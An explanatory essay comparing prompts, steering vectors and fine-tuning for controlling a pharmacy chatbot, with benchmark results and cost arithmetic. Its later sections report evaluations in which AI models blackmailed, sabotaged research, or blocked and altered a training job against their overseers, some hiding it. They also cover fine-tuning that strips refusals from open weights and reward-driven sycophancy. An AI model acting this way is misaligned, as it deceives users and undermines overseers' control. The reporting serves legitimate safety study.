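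Repeating the same method on a new model doesn't guarantee the same result either. On the Llama models, an adapter trained on all three review collections averaged about two points lower across all the sentiment tests than one trained only on Yelp reviews. On Mistral, the gap was six points. Applying Astra to Gemma is a more extreme case, because Gemma barely had the fault that Astra had repaired in Qwen.

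The pharmacy should therefore keep the conversations and scripts from which it made its add-ons, as well as the finished files. Remaking a small add-on can be quick. Syed's edits and Barry's linear program each took minutes. Checking it will usually take longer, because the pharmacy has to run the new model through all the test conversations with every add-on attached.

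## Comparing the methods on the same tests

Most of the studies described so far test one kind of control on their own tasks, so nobody can rank the methods by comparing their scores. Ostermann and colleagues note that researchers seldom compare steering directly with fine-tuning. A few recent studies have tested prompts, steering and fine-tuning on the same models and requests. The results mostly favour prompts, but the studies measure something rather different from whether a pharmacy assistant ever states a dose.

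### How to run a fair comparison

The pharmacy's engineers would change only the control method and keep the model, the customer questions and the grader the same. They need the uncontrolled model as one baseline and a plain written prompt as another, because a prompt is the cheapest thing they could use instead. They should also try each steering method at several strengths, since a comparison at a single strength can favour either side. Suppose they got these results on questions they had not used for building or tuning anything:

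| Control | Replies with a dose | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.0% | 2% |
| Steering, strength 0.5 | 3.0% | 1% |
| Steering, strength 1 | 1.5% | 3% |
| Steering, strength 2 | 0.4% | 9% |

Someone who counts only doses would pick steering at strength 2, and someone who counts only refusals would pick strength 0.5. On a graph of doses against refusals, steering forms a curve and the prompt is a single point. One control dominates another if it is better on one axis and no worse on the other. Here the prompt dominates steering at strength 1, and no strength of steering dominates the prompt. A pharmacy that cares far more about doses than refusals might still choose strength 2.

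A single combined score hides this choice. A common one takes a judge's marks from 0 to 2 for how clearly the reply expresses the wanted concept (C), how relevant it is to the request (I) and how fluent it is (F), and computes their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A reply that expresses the concept fully but only half addresses the question gets 3/(1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5, as does one that addresses the question fully but only hints at the concept.

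### AxBench, where this line of work began

That score comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tested 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, on two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. Each method had to bring the concept into answers to unrelated requests. The researchers chose the steering strength using half of the requests and computed the score on the other half.

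Prompting averaged 0.89, LoRA 0.62 and the best steering method 0.54. Full fine-tuning scored 0.68, but that score covers only the smaller model and 20 of the concepts. Difference of means, the simplest kind of steering vector, scored 0.24.

The same kinds of direction were much better at detecting a concept than at producing it. A linear probe ranked a text with the concept above one without it about 94% of the time, slightly more often than a prompted model did. Steering along the probe's direction, however, scored only 0.10. A team with access to activations may therefore benefit more from using them to build a filter than to steer the model.

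Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebutted the AxBench result for sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break activations down into many candidate features. Sparse autoencoders had scored 0.17 in AxBench, but with better feature labels and a strength tuned for each feature, they came close to the LoRA score. Prompting still did better. Jørgensen and Hansen add that the prompt baseline can seem unfair, because the developer trained the model to follow prompts. That is a reasonable complaint about AxBench as a test of interpretability research, but it matters less to the pharmacy, which benefits from that training without having to do it.

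### SteerScope: 23 methods and 15 measures

AxBench tested for side effects only in the steered replies. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested for them much more widely. Their test suite, SteerScope, was released that October and covers 19 steering methods, two kinds of prompt, LoRA and full fine-tuning, all on the same two Gemma models.

One of its 15 measures is success, meaning how clearly the reply expresses the concept, from 0 to 2. Eleven cover side effects:

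- relevance to the request, fluency and exact instruction-following
- general knowledge, language understanding and mathematics
- truthfulness and two kinds of social bias
- successful jailbreaks and refusals of harmless requests

The other three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages, how many training examples a method needs, and how much its results depend on which examples it gets. Yang and colleagues ran the tests that needed fewer resources on 500 concepts and the more demanding ones on 50. They had the resources to run full fine-tuning for only 20. They tested most steering methods at 14 different strengths.

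The combined side effect is the average of eleven differences, one for each side effect. Each difference is the original model's score minus the controlled model's, divided by the range of the scale, with the sign reversed where lower is better. On both models, no steering method beat the prompt on success without a larger combined side effect.

Heyman and Vandeputte's gated vectors show why the wider tests matter. In their own tests, a version applied at every layer beat prompting on all three models in one test and on three of four in another. In SteerScope, this version raised the success score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, but the eleven side-effect measures got worse by an average of 11% and 12% of their ranges, respectively.

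The next table, from SteerScope's language tests, shows changes from the uncontrolled model on English requests. It covers 50 concepts for every method except full fine-tuning, which has 13 on the smaller model and 15 on the larger. "Combined" is the gain in the AxBench score.

| Method | Concept gained, 2B | Relevance lost, 2B | Combined, 2B | Concept gained, 9B | Relevance lost, 9B | Combined, 9B |
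|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| Fixed one-line prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.45 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Gated vectors, every layer | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 1.18 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

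The gated vectors had the best combined scores, but they lost four to five times as much relevance as the model-written prompt. The prompts also differed greatly from each other. On the larger model, replies to the one-line prompt expressed the concept more strongly than those produced with the gated vectors, but strayed further from the question. Yang and colleagues tried each prompt in only one form, so they may well have underestimated what prompting can do.

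On the larger model, LoRA and full fine-tuning produced text that expressed the concept less, was less relevant and was less fluent than text produced with the model-written prompt. With 24 training examples per concept instead of 144, LoRA's combined gain was 0.39 on the smaller model and 0.09 on the larger, and full fine-tuning's was 0.37 and 0.32.

These figures are weak evidence against training in general. The training replies came from a model told to include the concept even if the result was not fully coherent, so fine-tuning on them could teach a model to stray from the question. The LoRA adapters also covered only four layers, and Thinking Machines found that the choice of layers matters a lot. The pharmacy would train on many more replies, and they would answer the customer properly.

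The combined side effect arbitrarily gives all eleven measures equal weight. Yang and colleagues therefore drew a million random sets of weights and checked how often any other method dominated the model-written prompt. This happened in less than 0.2% of cases on both models when the weights were drawn evenly from all the possibilities. It happened in 11% of cases on the smaller model and 8% on the larger when the draw favoured sets that put most of the weight on a few measures. A team that cares about only one or two side effects could therefore find a method that beats the prompt.

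An average can also hide a serious failure. If successful jailbreaks rose by 55 percentage points and nothing else changed, the combined side effect would be only 0.05. The separate measures also matter because methods that did well on most side effects did not reliably do well on refusals of harmless requests.

The English results did not always hold in other languages. On requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the model-written prompt kept 100% of its combined gain on the smaller model and 95% on the larger. LoRA kept 92% and 94%, full fine-tuning 68% and 83%, and difference of means 46% and 88%. LoRA's loss of relevance on the larger model grew from 0.19 to 0.51. The engineers need test questions in Spanish if some of the pharmacy's customers write in it.

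Predicting side effects from the steering vectors would take less work than testing for them all. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others on three models. The similarity between two directions explained at most 23% of these effects. Li and colleagues found that overlap with the refusal direction predicted harmful answers under attack very well, but evidently this doesn't hold for behaviours in general. The 2026 paper also gives a method for ranking the likely side effects, which could help engineers decide what to test first.

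### Broad aims and exact wording

Steering also gets worse as the target becomes more specific. Xu, Xu and colleagues tested this in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (March 2026), using 72 concepts on three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion weights. A broad target might be to sound enthusiastic, a narrower one to show enthusiasm through celebratory emphasis, and an exact one to include the word "hooray". Each concept had 70 examples for training, 5 for choosing the steering strength and 30 for testing.

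These are harmonic means on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged over the three models and over language, sentiment and personality:

| Method | Broad aim | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Difference of means | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| Trained steering vector | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

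For broad aims, steering tied with the plain prompt, but adding three worked examples to the prompt put it ahead again. For exact wording, difference-of-means steering had almost no effect, and increasing its strength often damaged the text without producing the required word.

A vector might therefore make the pharmacy's assistant sound warmer, but it is a poor way to make every reply include "please ask your pharmacist". The study did not test prohibitions. A ban on doses is specific in meaning but has to cover many wordings, so it doesn't fit neatly into any of the three columns.

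### Why instruction-tuned models may resist steering

All the tests above used instruction-tuned models. In June 2026, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues compared tuned models with their base versions in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion weights and SmolLM3, which has 3 billion. For each of 60 concepts, such as carrots or chemistry, each model wrote 1,000 continuations of requests like "Tell a story" with each method. Another model scored the continuations from 0 to 2.

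On base models, the three steering methods could add the concept, but they made the text much less fluent. One steered model wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. On tuned models, the concept scores barely rose above those of the unsteered model, while fluency stayed close to the maximum of 2. Prompts and fine-tuning added the concept more successfully and kept the text fluent. The study fine-tuned only a rank-2 LoRA adapter, on 400 sentences per concept, so it is not evidence about full fine-tuning.

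Macocco and colleagues suggest that tuned models are generally much harder to steer, but Xu and colleagues used difference of means to raise the broad-aim score of tuned models from 0.99 to 2.79. Xu and colleagues adjusted the steering strength for each concept, whereas Macocco and colleagues describe a search over settings only for the adapters, which may explain part of the gap. The safer conclusion is that a vector that works on a base model may do nothing on the tuned version.

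Removing a property gave the opposite ranking. On prompts meant to elicit toxic text, all three steering methods reduced toxicity more than prompting or fine-tuning did. The prompting method used simple requests such as "refrain from saying anything harmful", and fine-tuning trained the adapter on 455 examples of a toxic opening with a harmless continuation. Macocco and colleagues acknowledge that better prompts might do better and that they tried to remove only toxicity. The result still matters for the pharmacy because its rule also requires keeping something out of replies. But toxicity can affect a whole reply, whereas a dose may be two words in an otherwise harmless one, so steering might not have the same advantage there.

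The study also found that perplexity, which many steering papers use to show that their output is still fluent, had zero correlation with the judge's fluency marks. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, so endless repetition scores well because it is easy to predict. The share of distinct words in each text had a correlation of 0.81 with the fluency marks and takes very little compute.

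### Using a prompt and a vector together

A team can also combine steering with prompting. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) tested the combination on summaries of chats, news and scientific papers. They used 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion weights, and usually 250 articles per setting. They tried to control topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity, using steering vectors computed as differences of means from 100 pairs of examples.

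Prompting hardly affected the quality of the summaries but gave weaker control than steering on small models. On Llama 1B, a prompt for optimism raised the sentiment score from −0.08 to 0.27. Steering without that prompt reached 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. On larger models, the two methods were about equally effective.

Combining a prompt with a vector gave the strongest control and, at moderate strengths, the best balance between control and quality. On Gemma 12B, the combination at a vector strength of 0.5 moved sentiment about as far as the vector alone did at 1.5. A lower strength is useful because strong steering first added false details that suited the target, such as happy events that were missing from the article, and then made the text repetitive. A pharmacy that steers too hard for a reassuring tone could end up with false reassurances about medicines.

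The combination also has risks. Above strength 1, it sometimes harmed summaries more than steering alone did. On Llama 3B, it produced strongly toxic text at moderate strengths, which neither method did alone.

Braun and colleagues found that larger models were easier to steer and degraded less when steered, but Macocco and colleagues found that steering became less effective as models grew. The tasks and settings differ too much to say which trend would hold for models larger than those either group tested.

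### How far the results apply to the pharmacy

These studies show average changes in what models write, whereas the pharmacy needs to know how often a rare failure happens. Suppose a judge gave 2 to every reply without a dose and 0 to every reply with one. Raising the failure rate from 0.1% to 1% would lower the average by only 0.018. In SteerScope's English test, adding a random direction changed the larger model's concept score by 0.034. A tenfold rise in replies that give a dose could therefore be indistinguishable from noise in a comparison like this. None of the tests of success involved a user who keeps rewording a request to get round the control.

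The judges add more uncertainty. In AxBench's own check, five people each scored 30 texts. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.58 with theirs, compared with 0.57 between one person and another. The judge was therefore roughly as good as a single human rater, but the raters did not agree very closely. Jørgensen and Hansen found replies that fully matched the concept but still scored zero for it. Macocco and colleagues compared their judge with people on about 1,200 texts and found good agreement on whether the concept was present, but much less on whether the reply followed the request. Errors of this size may account for small differences between two leading methods, but are unlikely to account for large gaps, such as the one between 0.13 and 2.98 for exact wording.

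The models are also small by the standards of late 2026. Apart from the work on summaries, which used models with up to 70 billion weights, the main comparisons used no model with more than 14 billion. In AxBench, the average score for prompting rose from 0.71 on the smaller Gemma model to 1.07 on the larger, while the best steering method did slightly worse on the larger model. Prompting may therefore have a bigger lead on stronger models, but nobody has shown this with a frontier model.

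The safest result to apply is the order in which to try the methods. The pharmacy should start with a good prompt and adopt a more complicated method only if that method does better on the pharmacy's own graph of doses against wrong refusals. If the pharmacy already runs an open-weight model and the prompt leaves the tone too flat, a mild steering vector is worth testing alongside the prompt. If a sentence must appear word for word, the engineers can have ordinary software add it.

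The rankings of LoRA and full fine-tuning don't carry over to the engineers' case, because those models were trained on a different task. The toxicity result also doesn't show which method best keeps doses out of the model's answers. To find out, the engineers would have to test the prompt, the adapter and the filter on the same questions from parents, with enough conversations to measure a failure rate near one in a thousand.

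## Working out the cost

If two methods pass the pharmacy's tests equally well, the engineers can choose the cheaper one. The total cost includes one-time costs, the cost of each request, and upkeep, only some of which appear on a price list.

One-time costs cover collecting examples, training, and the first round of testing. Filters and probes need labelled examples, just as adapters do.

The cost per request includes extra tokens, such as a long prompt, and extra passes through the model or a second model. It also includes memory, which is easy to overlook because it isn't billed separately. The server stores activations for every token in an ongoing conversation. For Llama 3.1 8B, this takes 131,072 bytes per token (32 layers × 2 lists per layer × 1,024 numbers per list × 2 bytes per number). An 80-gigabyte GPU has about 64 gigabytes left after loading the model, enough for about 700 conversations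 of 700 tokens each. If every conversation also stores its own copy of a 3,000-token prompt, only about 130 fit. Sharing one copy of the prompt brings the number back to nearly 700.

Upkeep means repeating part of the one-time work when the base model changes. Even a prompt needs new tests.

### The break-even point

Let c be the cost of a request to the model alone and e the extra cost that an add-on brings to each request. After N requests, the totals are

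retraining: one-time cost of retraining + N × c
add-on: one-time cost of the add-on + N × (c + e)

Setting them equal gives

N = (one-time cost of retraining − one-time cost of the add-on) / e

Below N requests the add-on is cheaper, and above N retraining is.

Suppose, using invented prices, that a request costs $0.002 and retraining costs $8,140 more up front. A method that makes each request 5.07 times as expensive, roughly AlignBeam's slowdown, adds 4.07 × $0.002 = $0.00814 per request. Retraining becomes cheaper overall after 8,140 / 0.00814 = 1 million requests. A method that adds 1%, like Anthropic's latest classifiers, costs an extra $0.00002 per request, so retraining becomes cheaper only after 407 million requests.

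The formula assumes that both methods work equally well and that a retrained model costs no more per request than the original. It also assumes that prices stay the same, that the team pays only for the computing it uses, and that the model remains available for all N requests. At late-2026 prices, several of these assumptions fail for a business as small as the pharmacy.

### A small LoRA run at late-2026 prices

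The pharmacy could replace its 3,000-token prompt with a LoRA adapter, which is cheaper to train than a full copy of the model. Suppose it has 3,000 example conversations of 1,000 tokens each, trains on 2,700 of them for three passes, and checks progress on the other 300 after each pass. Together AI's *Fine-Tuning Pricing* (2025) gives the usual way to count the tokens:

passes × training tokens + checks × validation tokens = 3 × 2.7 million + 3 × 0.3 million = 9 million

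Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists what the company charges for LoRA training on its Tinker service. It bills validation at the training price, so the whole run would cost:

| Model | Price per million training tokens | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | $0.44 | $3.96 |
| Inkling 2 Small | $1.50 | $13.50 |
| GLM-5.3 | $14.58 | $131.22 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $32.00 | $288.00 |

Renting a GPU directly may be cheaper. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, estimated that Tinker costs roughly two to four times as much as raw GPU time for small models. The estimate is worth checking because it appeared on the blog of Beam, a cloud-computing vendor. LoRA training takes about four operations per weight for each token, or 3.2 × 10^16 for a million tokens on an 8-billion-parameter model. An Nvidia H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second at the usual precision. If training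 reaches 20% to 40% of that speed, a million tokens take between 81 and 162 seconds. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* lists H100 time at $3.10 an hour in November 2026, so the raw cost is 7 to 14 cents. Tinker's price of 44 cents is three to six times that. Huynh's range is about right for a run at 20% of full speed, but the pharmacy would save at most about three dollars by renting.

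People's time costs far more. If a pharmacist earning $60 an hour spends two minutes checking each example, the 3,000 examples cost $6,000. Writing and revising a prompt might take ten hours, or $600 at the same rate. Training on Inkling 2 Small, Thinking Machines' own model, therefore costs $5,413.50 more up front than the prompt ($6,013.50 − $600).

Suppose each request adds 500 tokens of conversation to the prompt and gets a 200-token reply, with the model's reasoning off. For Inkling 2 Small, Thinking Machines charges $0.30 per million input tokens, $0.03 per million cached input tokens, and $1.00 per million output tokens. Without the prompt, a request costs $0.00035. The prompt adds $0.00009 if it is always cached and $0.0009 if it is never cached. The table also includes the two multipliers from the illustration, with the same up-front difference.

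| Add-on | Extra cost per request | Break-even point | Time at 50,000 requests a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, cached | $0.00009 | 60 million requests | 100 years |
| Prompt, not cached | $0.0009 | 6 million | 10 years |
| Method that costs 5.07 times as much | $0.0014 | 3.8 million | 6 years |
| Method that adds 1% | $0.0000035 | 1.5 billion | 2,600 years |

The pharmacy should keep its prompt, which costs $4.50 a month if cached. A company with 50 million requests a month would recover the cost of the adapter in about five weeks.

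These results depend heavily on the $6,000 cost of the examples. If the examples were free, the adapter would be cheaper from the first request, because the training run costs $13.50 and the work on the prompt costs $600. More realistically, Kimi K3.1 Pro could write the examples for about $75 in output tokens, and the pharmacist could check 300 of them for $600. The break-even point would then fall to just under a million requests, or 20 months. But 2,700 examples about medicines would go unchecked, and a mistake that recurs in them could end up in the assistant's answers.

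On a hosted model, retraining can cost more per request as well as more up front. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists prices for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, though the company has closed fine-tuning to new customers. The training run would cost about $45. Each request would then cost $0.00104 without the long prompt, nearly six times the $0.00018 for GPT-6 Luna with the whole prompt cached, so the training cost would never be recovered. GPT-4.1 mini costs more mostly because it is older, but customers cannot fine-tune GPT-6 Luna.

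### Paying for a GPU by the hour

A team that wants to steer a model or change its word probabilities usually has to rent a GPU and run an open-weight model on it. At $3.10 an hour, one H100 costs $2,263 a month. The pharmacy's 50,000 requests would cost $22 a month on Inkling 2 Small, with the prompt cached. The private GPU therefore adds about $2,240 a month, whereas the most expensive add-on in the table above adds about $71.

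Estimates of the rental price of an H100 vary with the data used. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of completed rentals in mid-October, at $2.74 an hour, with a sample of 36 advertised rates, whose median was $3.53. Renting one H100 for a month costs about $2,000 at the first price and $2,580 at the second. The samples differ, so the gap doesn't show how much a customer can save by negotiating.

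Once the pharmacy is renting a GPU, an add-on costs nothing extra until the GPU is full. A request arrives every 53 seconds on average, so even a method that takes 17 seconds per reply and handles one request at a time would use only about a third of the GPU's time. While the GPU has spare capacity, e in the break-even formula is zero, and retraining never pays for itself by saving computation. The cost rises in a single step when traffic grows enough to need a second GPU. Because customers don't arrive evenly, queues at busy hours may force the pharmacy to rent one much earlier than it would if requests were evenly spaced.

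### Ten customers who want different behaviour

Suppose a company runs assistants for ten pharmacies, each with its own rules and 50,000 requests a month. It could fine-tune ten full copies of Llama 3.1 8B, train ten rank-16 adapters, or write ten 3,000-token prompts.

| | Ten full copies | Ten adapters | Ten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files to store | 160 GB | 16.9 GB | 16 GB, plus about 120 kilobytes of text |
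| GPU memory for weights and cached prompts | 160 GB | 16.9 GB | 19.9 GB |
| H100s needed | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| GPU rent per month | $6,789 | $2,263 | $2,263 |

The full copies need three GPUs because one 80-gigabyte GPU can hold four copies and still have room for conversations. The server can't process requests for different copies together, so a busy pharmacy may wait while other copies sit idle. Renting a separate GPU for each copy would avoid that wait but cost $22,630 a month. According to Together AI's *Pricing*, the company bills reserved hardware by the minute, whereas its shared models cost nothing when nobody uses them.

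A cached prompt takes up more GPU memory than an adapter. The text of a 3,000-token prompt is only about 12 kilobytes, but its stored activations take up 393 megabytes, over four times the size of an 88-megabyte adapter. The difference hardly matters with ten customers, but with two hundred, the prompts would need 79 gigabytes, more than the GPU has left after loading the model. The adapters would need 18 gigabytes.

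Prompts don't need a private GPU. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the same rates for short requests to Claude Haiku 5.5 as OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Luna. On either model, the ten pharmacies' requests would cost about $90 a month in total, plus a little for storing the prompts. If a pharmacy gets only a few requests an hour, a prompt stored for five minutes will often expire before the next conversation. Anthropic will store a prompt for an hour at twice the normal input price, and OpenAI will store one for 12 hours at 2.5 times the normal price.

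On the earlier assumptions, the one-time cost is $60,000 for ten sets of checked examples or $6,000 for ten prompts. If the pharmacies share most of their rules, the company can reuse many of the examples and most of the prompt. Whichever method it chooses, it still has to test ten behaviours with 3,000 conversations each, or 30,000 in total.

### When slowness matters more than money

A method that makes replies five times slower could turn a 3-second wait into a 15-second one. Over 50,000 requests a month, the pharmacy's customers would wait an extra 167 hours in total. If their time is worth even $10 an hour, that is $1,670, whereas the extra computing would cost about $71 at Inkling 2 Small's prices. The pharmacy doesn't pay for its customers' time, but some of them will give up and telephone, and staff will have to spend time answering those calls.

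Delays add up when each step depends on the one before. For an agent that takes 200 steps, an extra 12 seconds per step adds 40 minutes. Work that can run in parallel adds less delay. A server with spare capacity can write four drafts in little more time than one, although all four cost money. An output filter may need very little computation, but if it holds back a reply until the last word, the customer sees a blank screen while the model is writing.

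Anthropic's prices roughly indicate what speed is worth to customers. For Claude Opus 5.5, fast mode doubles the token price and produces up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second. Batch processing halves the price for customers who can wait, so a team that summarises supplier leaflets overnight can use a slow method and pay less per token. Fast mode can't fully make up for a fivefold slowdown, and it doesn't help with methods that need the model's activations.

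### Falling prices and short-lived models

Silicon Data's index tracks what customers pay for a million tokens, averaged over open and proprietary models. It fell from $0.80 on November 15, 2026, to $0.65 on November 21. The index gives more weight to models that people use more, so it also falls when customers move to cheaper models, even if no listed price changes. Anthropic's list prices show the longer trend, from $15 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4 to $4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

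Cheaper tokens favour add-ons. If the price of tokens halves, so does the extra cost of a long prompt, and the break-even point doubles. A steady fall can mean that retraining never breaks even. Suppose retraining saves S dollars a year at today's prices, and token prices halve every year. After t years, it has saved

S × (1 − 2^(−t)) / ln 2

which never exceeds 1.44 × S. For the uncached prompt, S is 600,000 × $0.0009 = $540, so the total saving stays below $780 forever. The ten-year break-even point in the table assumed constant prices. With prices halving each year, the adapter would never recover its extra $5,413.50, most of which is wages.

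Prices don't always fall, however. Huynh reported that Tinker's price for training Qwen3-8B would rise from $0.40 to $0.44 per million tokens in July 2026, and Thinking Machines now lists the higher price. GPU rents have moved in both directions. In the index from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the price of an H100 fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. But SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year contracts rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. More recently, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. A team that signs a long contract could be paying well above the market price a few months later.

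A customer usually gets cheaper tokens by switching to a newer model, and sometimes the provider forces the switch. Thinking Machines retired 19 models on June 12, 2026, including Qwen3.5-27B, and set October 23 as the retirement date for Qwen3.6-27B. A team that moved to Qwen3.6-27B in June had about four months before it needed to move again. The pharmacy could keep running an old open-weight model itself, but it would then have to pay for its own GPU.

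In four months the pharmacy handles 200,000 requests, far fewer than any break-even point in the table. But it can reuse its examples when the model changes, so it pays the $6,000 only once. Repeating the LoRA run costs $13.50 and saves $18 in cached prompt tokens over those four months, both small amounts compared with the cost of testing.

Generating 3,000 test conversations of five requests each costs $6.60 on Inkling 2 Small. Having a pharmacist spend a minute reading each one adds $3,000. Claude Sonnet 5.5 could grade them for about $7 at the batch price, assuming 2,000 tokens to read and a 50-token verdict for each conversation, and the pharmacist could check 300 of its verdicts for $300. With three model changes a year, testing would cost about $940 a year with Claude as the grader and $9,000 with the pharmacist reading every conversation, compared with the pharmacy's annual token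 bill of $264.

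## When to retrain, and what to check afterwards

At the pharmacy's volume, retraining would cost more than it saves in tokens. A team that size has reason to retrain only when no add-on can produce the behaviour, or when none can keep it in place. This can happen when the model lacks a skill, when it has to behave well over long tasks with tools, when other people will run the weights, or when good conduct takes judgement that a filter can't supply.

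### When the model lacks the skill

Most add-ons make a model more or less likely to do something it can already do. Proxy-tuning, for example, closed nearly all of the gap to a tuned model in the manner of its answers, but only about half of the gap in mathematics. New facts are the clearest example of something a model lacks. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, trained Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, with each fact reworded as 20 short conversations. The model answered about 6% of questions on these facts correctly before training and 93% afterwards.

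Supplying facts through a prompt is often cheaper than retraining. The pharmacy's opening hours take up one line of the prompt, and the assistant can look up prices. Training makes more sense for an ability that a page of text can't convey, such as writing well in a language the model handles poorly.

The team should also check that the model lacks the ability. Sampling methods have recovered some reasoning ability without training, and the weight edits that raised Qwen3.5-0.8B's mathematics scores did so mostly by stopping it from repeating itself. One way to check is to sample a hundred answers to each of several hard problems. If some are correct, a better prompt or a way of choosing among the answers may be enough. If none are, the team will probably need worked examples to train on, because reinforcement learning has nothing to reward when every attempt fails.

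### Long tasks with tools

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive in 37% of simulated runs even with prohibitions in the prompt. Anthropic then changed how it trained its models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace most of the problem to Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat without tools. That training had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but it didn't carry over to a model that read email and acted on it.

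The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. They then tested each version in three scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Size | Runs with misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
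| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Chats in which it advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers generated the replies with ethical reasons by adding an instruction to the system prompt, then removed that instruction before training. Training on the replies in effect moved the prompt's influence into the weights.

The advice chats gave the most encouraging result, because they involve no tools and the user, rather than the model, faces the dilemma. Developers can't write an example for every situation an agent might meet, so training has to carry over to unfamiliar ones. The quality of the replies mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing these chats, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. Without that step, misconduct was 19%.

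Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that closely copied the test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations unlike the training scenarios, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A low rate of misbehaviour on a test that resembles the training data is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

Even the better-trained models failed some later tests. Claude Opus 4.5 had shown no blackmail or sabotage in Anthropic's existing tests. Lynch and colleagues then put agents in a simulated AI company and gave them a training job that, in the scenario, they had already objected to. Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the job without permission in 8 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.6 did so in 13. Both told the team what they had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 runs and hid it in 11.

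The researchers kept adjusting the scenario to find failures, especially against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. Also, 13 interventions in only 20 runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%. Still, the training that removed blackmail did not reliably teach the models to leave a decision to the people in charge.

### Weights that other people will run

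People who download a model's weights can run the model without the developer's prompts and filters. Refusals learned in fine-tuning are stored in the weights, but they are easy to remove. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues report in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that further training can consistently undo existing protections within several hundred steps or fewer. They tested a more drastic remedy, keeping dangerous material out of the model's training from the start.

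The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A program searched every document for terms associated with biological threats, and about 8.4% of the pretraining documents contained at least two. The strictest filter discarded all of these documents, while a milder one used a small classifier to keep the harmless ones in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

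They then attacked the models by training them on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. The filtered models still resisted this attack after 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as models with protections added after pretraining. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly disabled circuit breaking, a method that trains adapters to scramble the model's activations on harmful text, but it did not teach the filtered models what the filter had kept out.

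The filtered models still did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, which is a serious gap in the protection. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and a supplied passage. The attack is also cheap, since each training run took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or roughly a hundred dollars at late-2026 H100 prices. The tests measured textbook-style knowledge in small models, so they don't show how much an attacker could achieve with a frontier model.

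Only organisations that train models from scratch can filter pretraining data. Even if the pharmacy could do this, it would be a poor fit, because the pharmacy's assistant reads leaflets that state doses and its customers never have access to the model's weights.

### Conduct that needs judgement

The pharmacy's assistant needs to disagree with a parent who writes "I think I should double the dose" and agree with one who writes "I think I should ring the pharmacist". A filter could at best withhold a bad reply, so the model itself has to produce a good one. How well it does so depends largely on training.

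Training can also make such conduct worse. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes that had each looked beneficial, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

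For example, suppose a frank reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. The frank reply scores higher on the main signal alone, but once ratings make up more than 30% of the total, the flattering reply scores higher and training makes it more likely.

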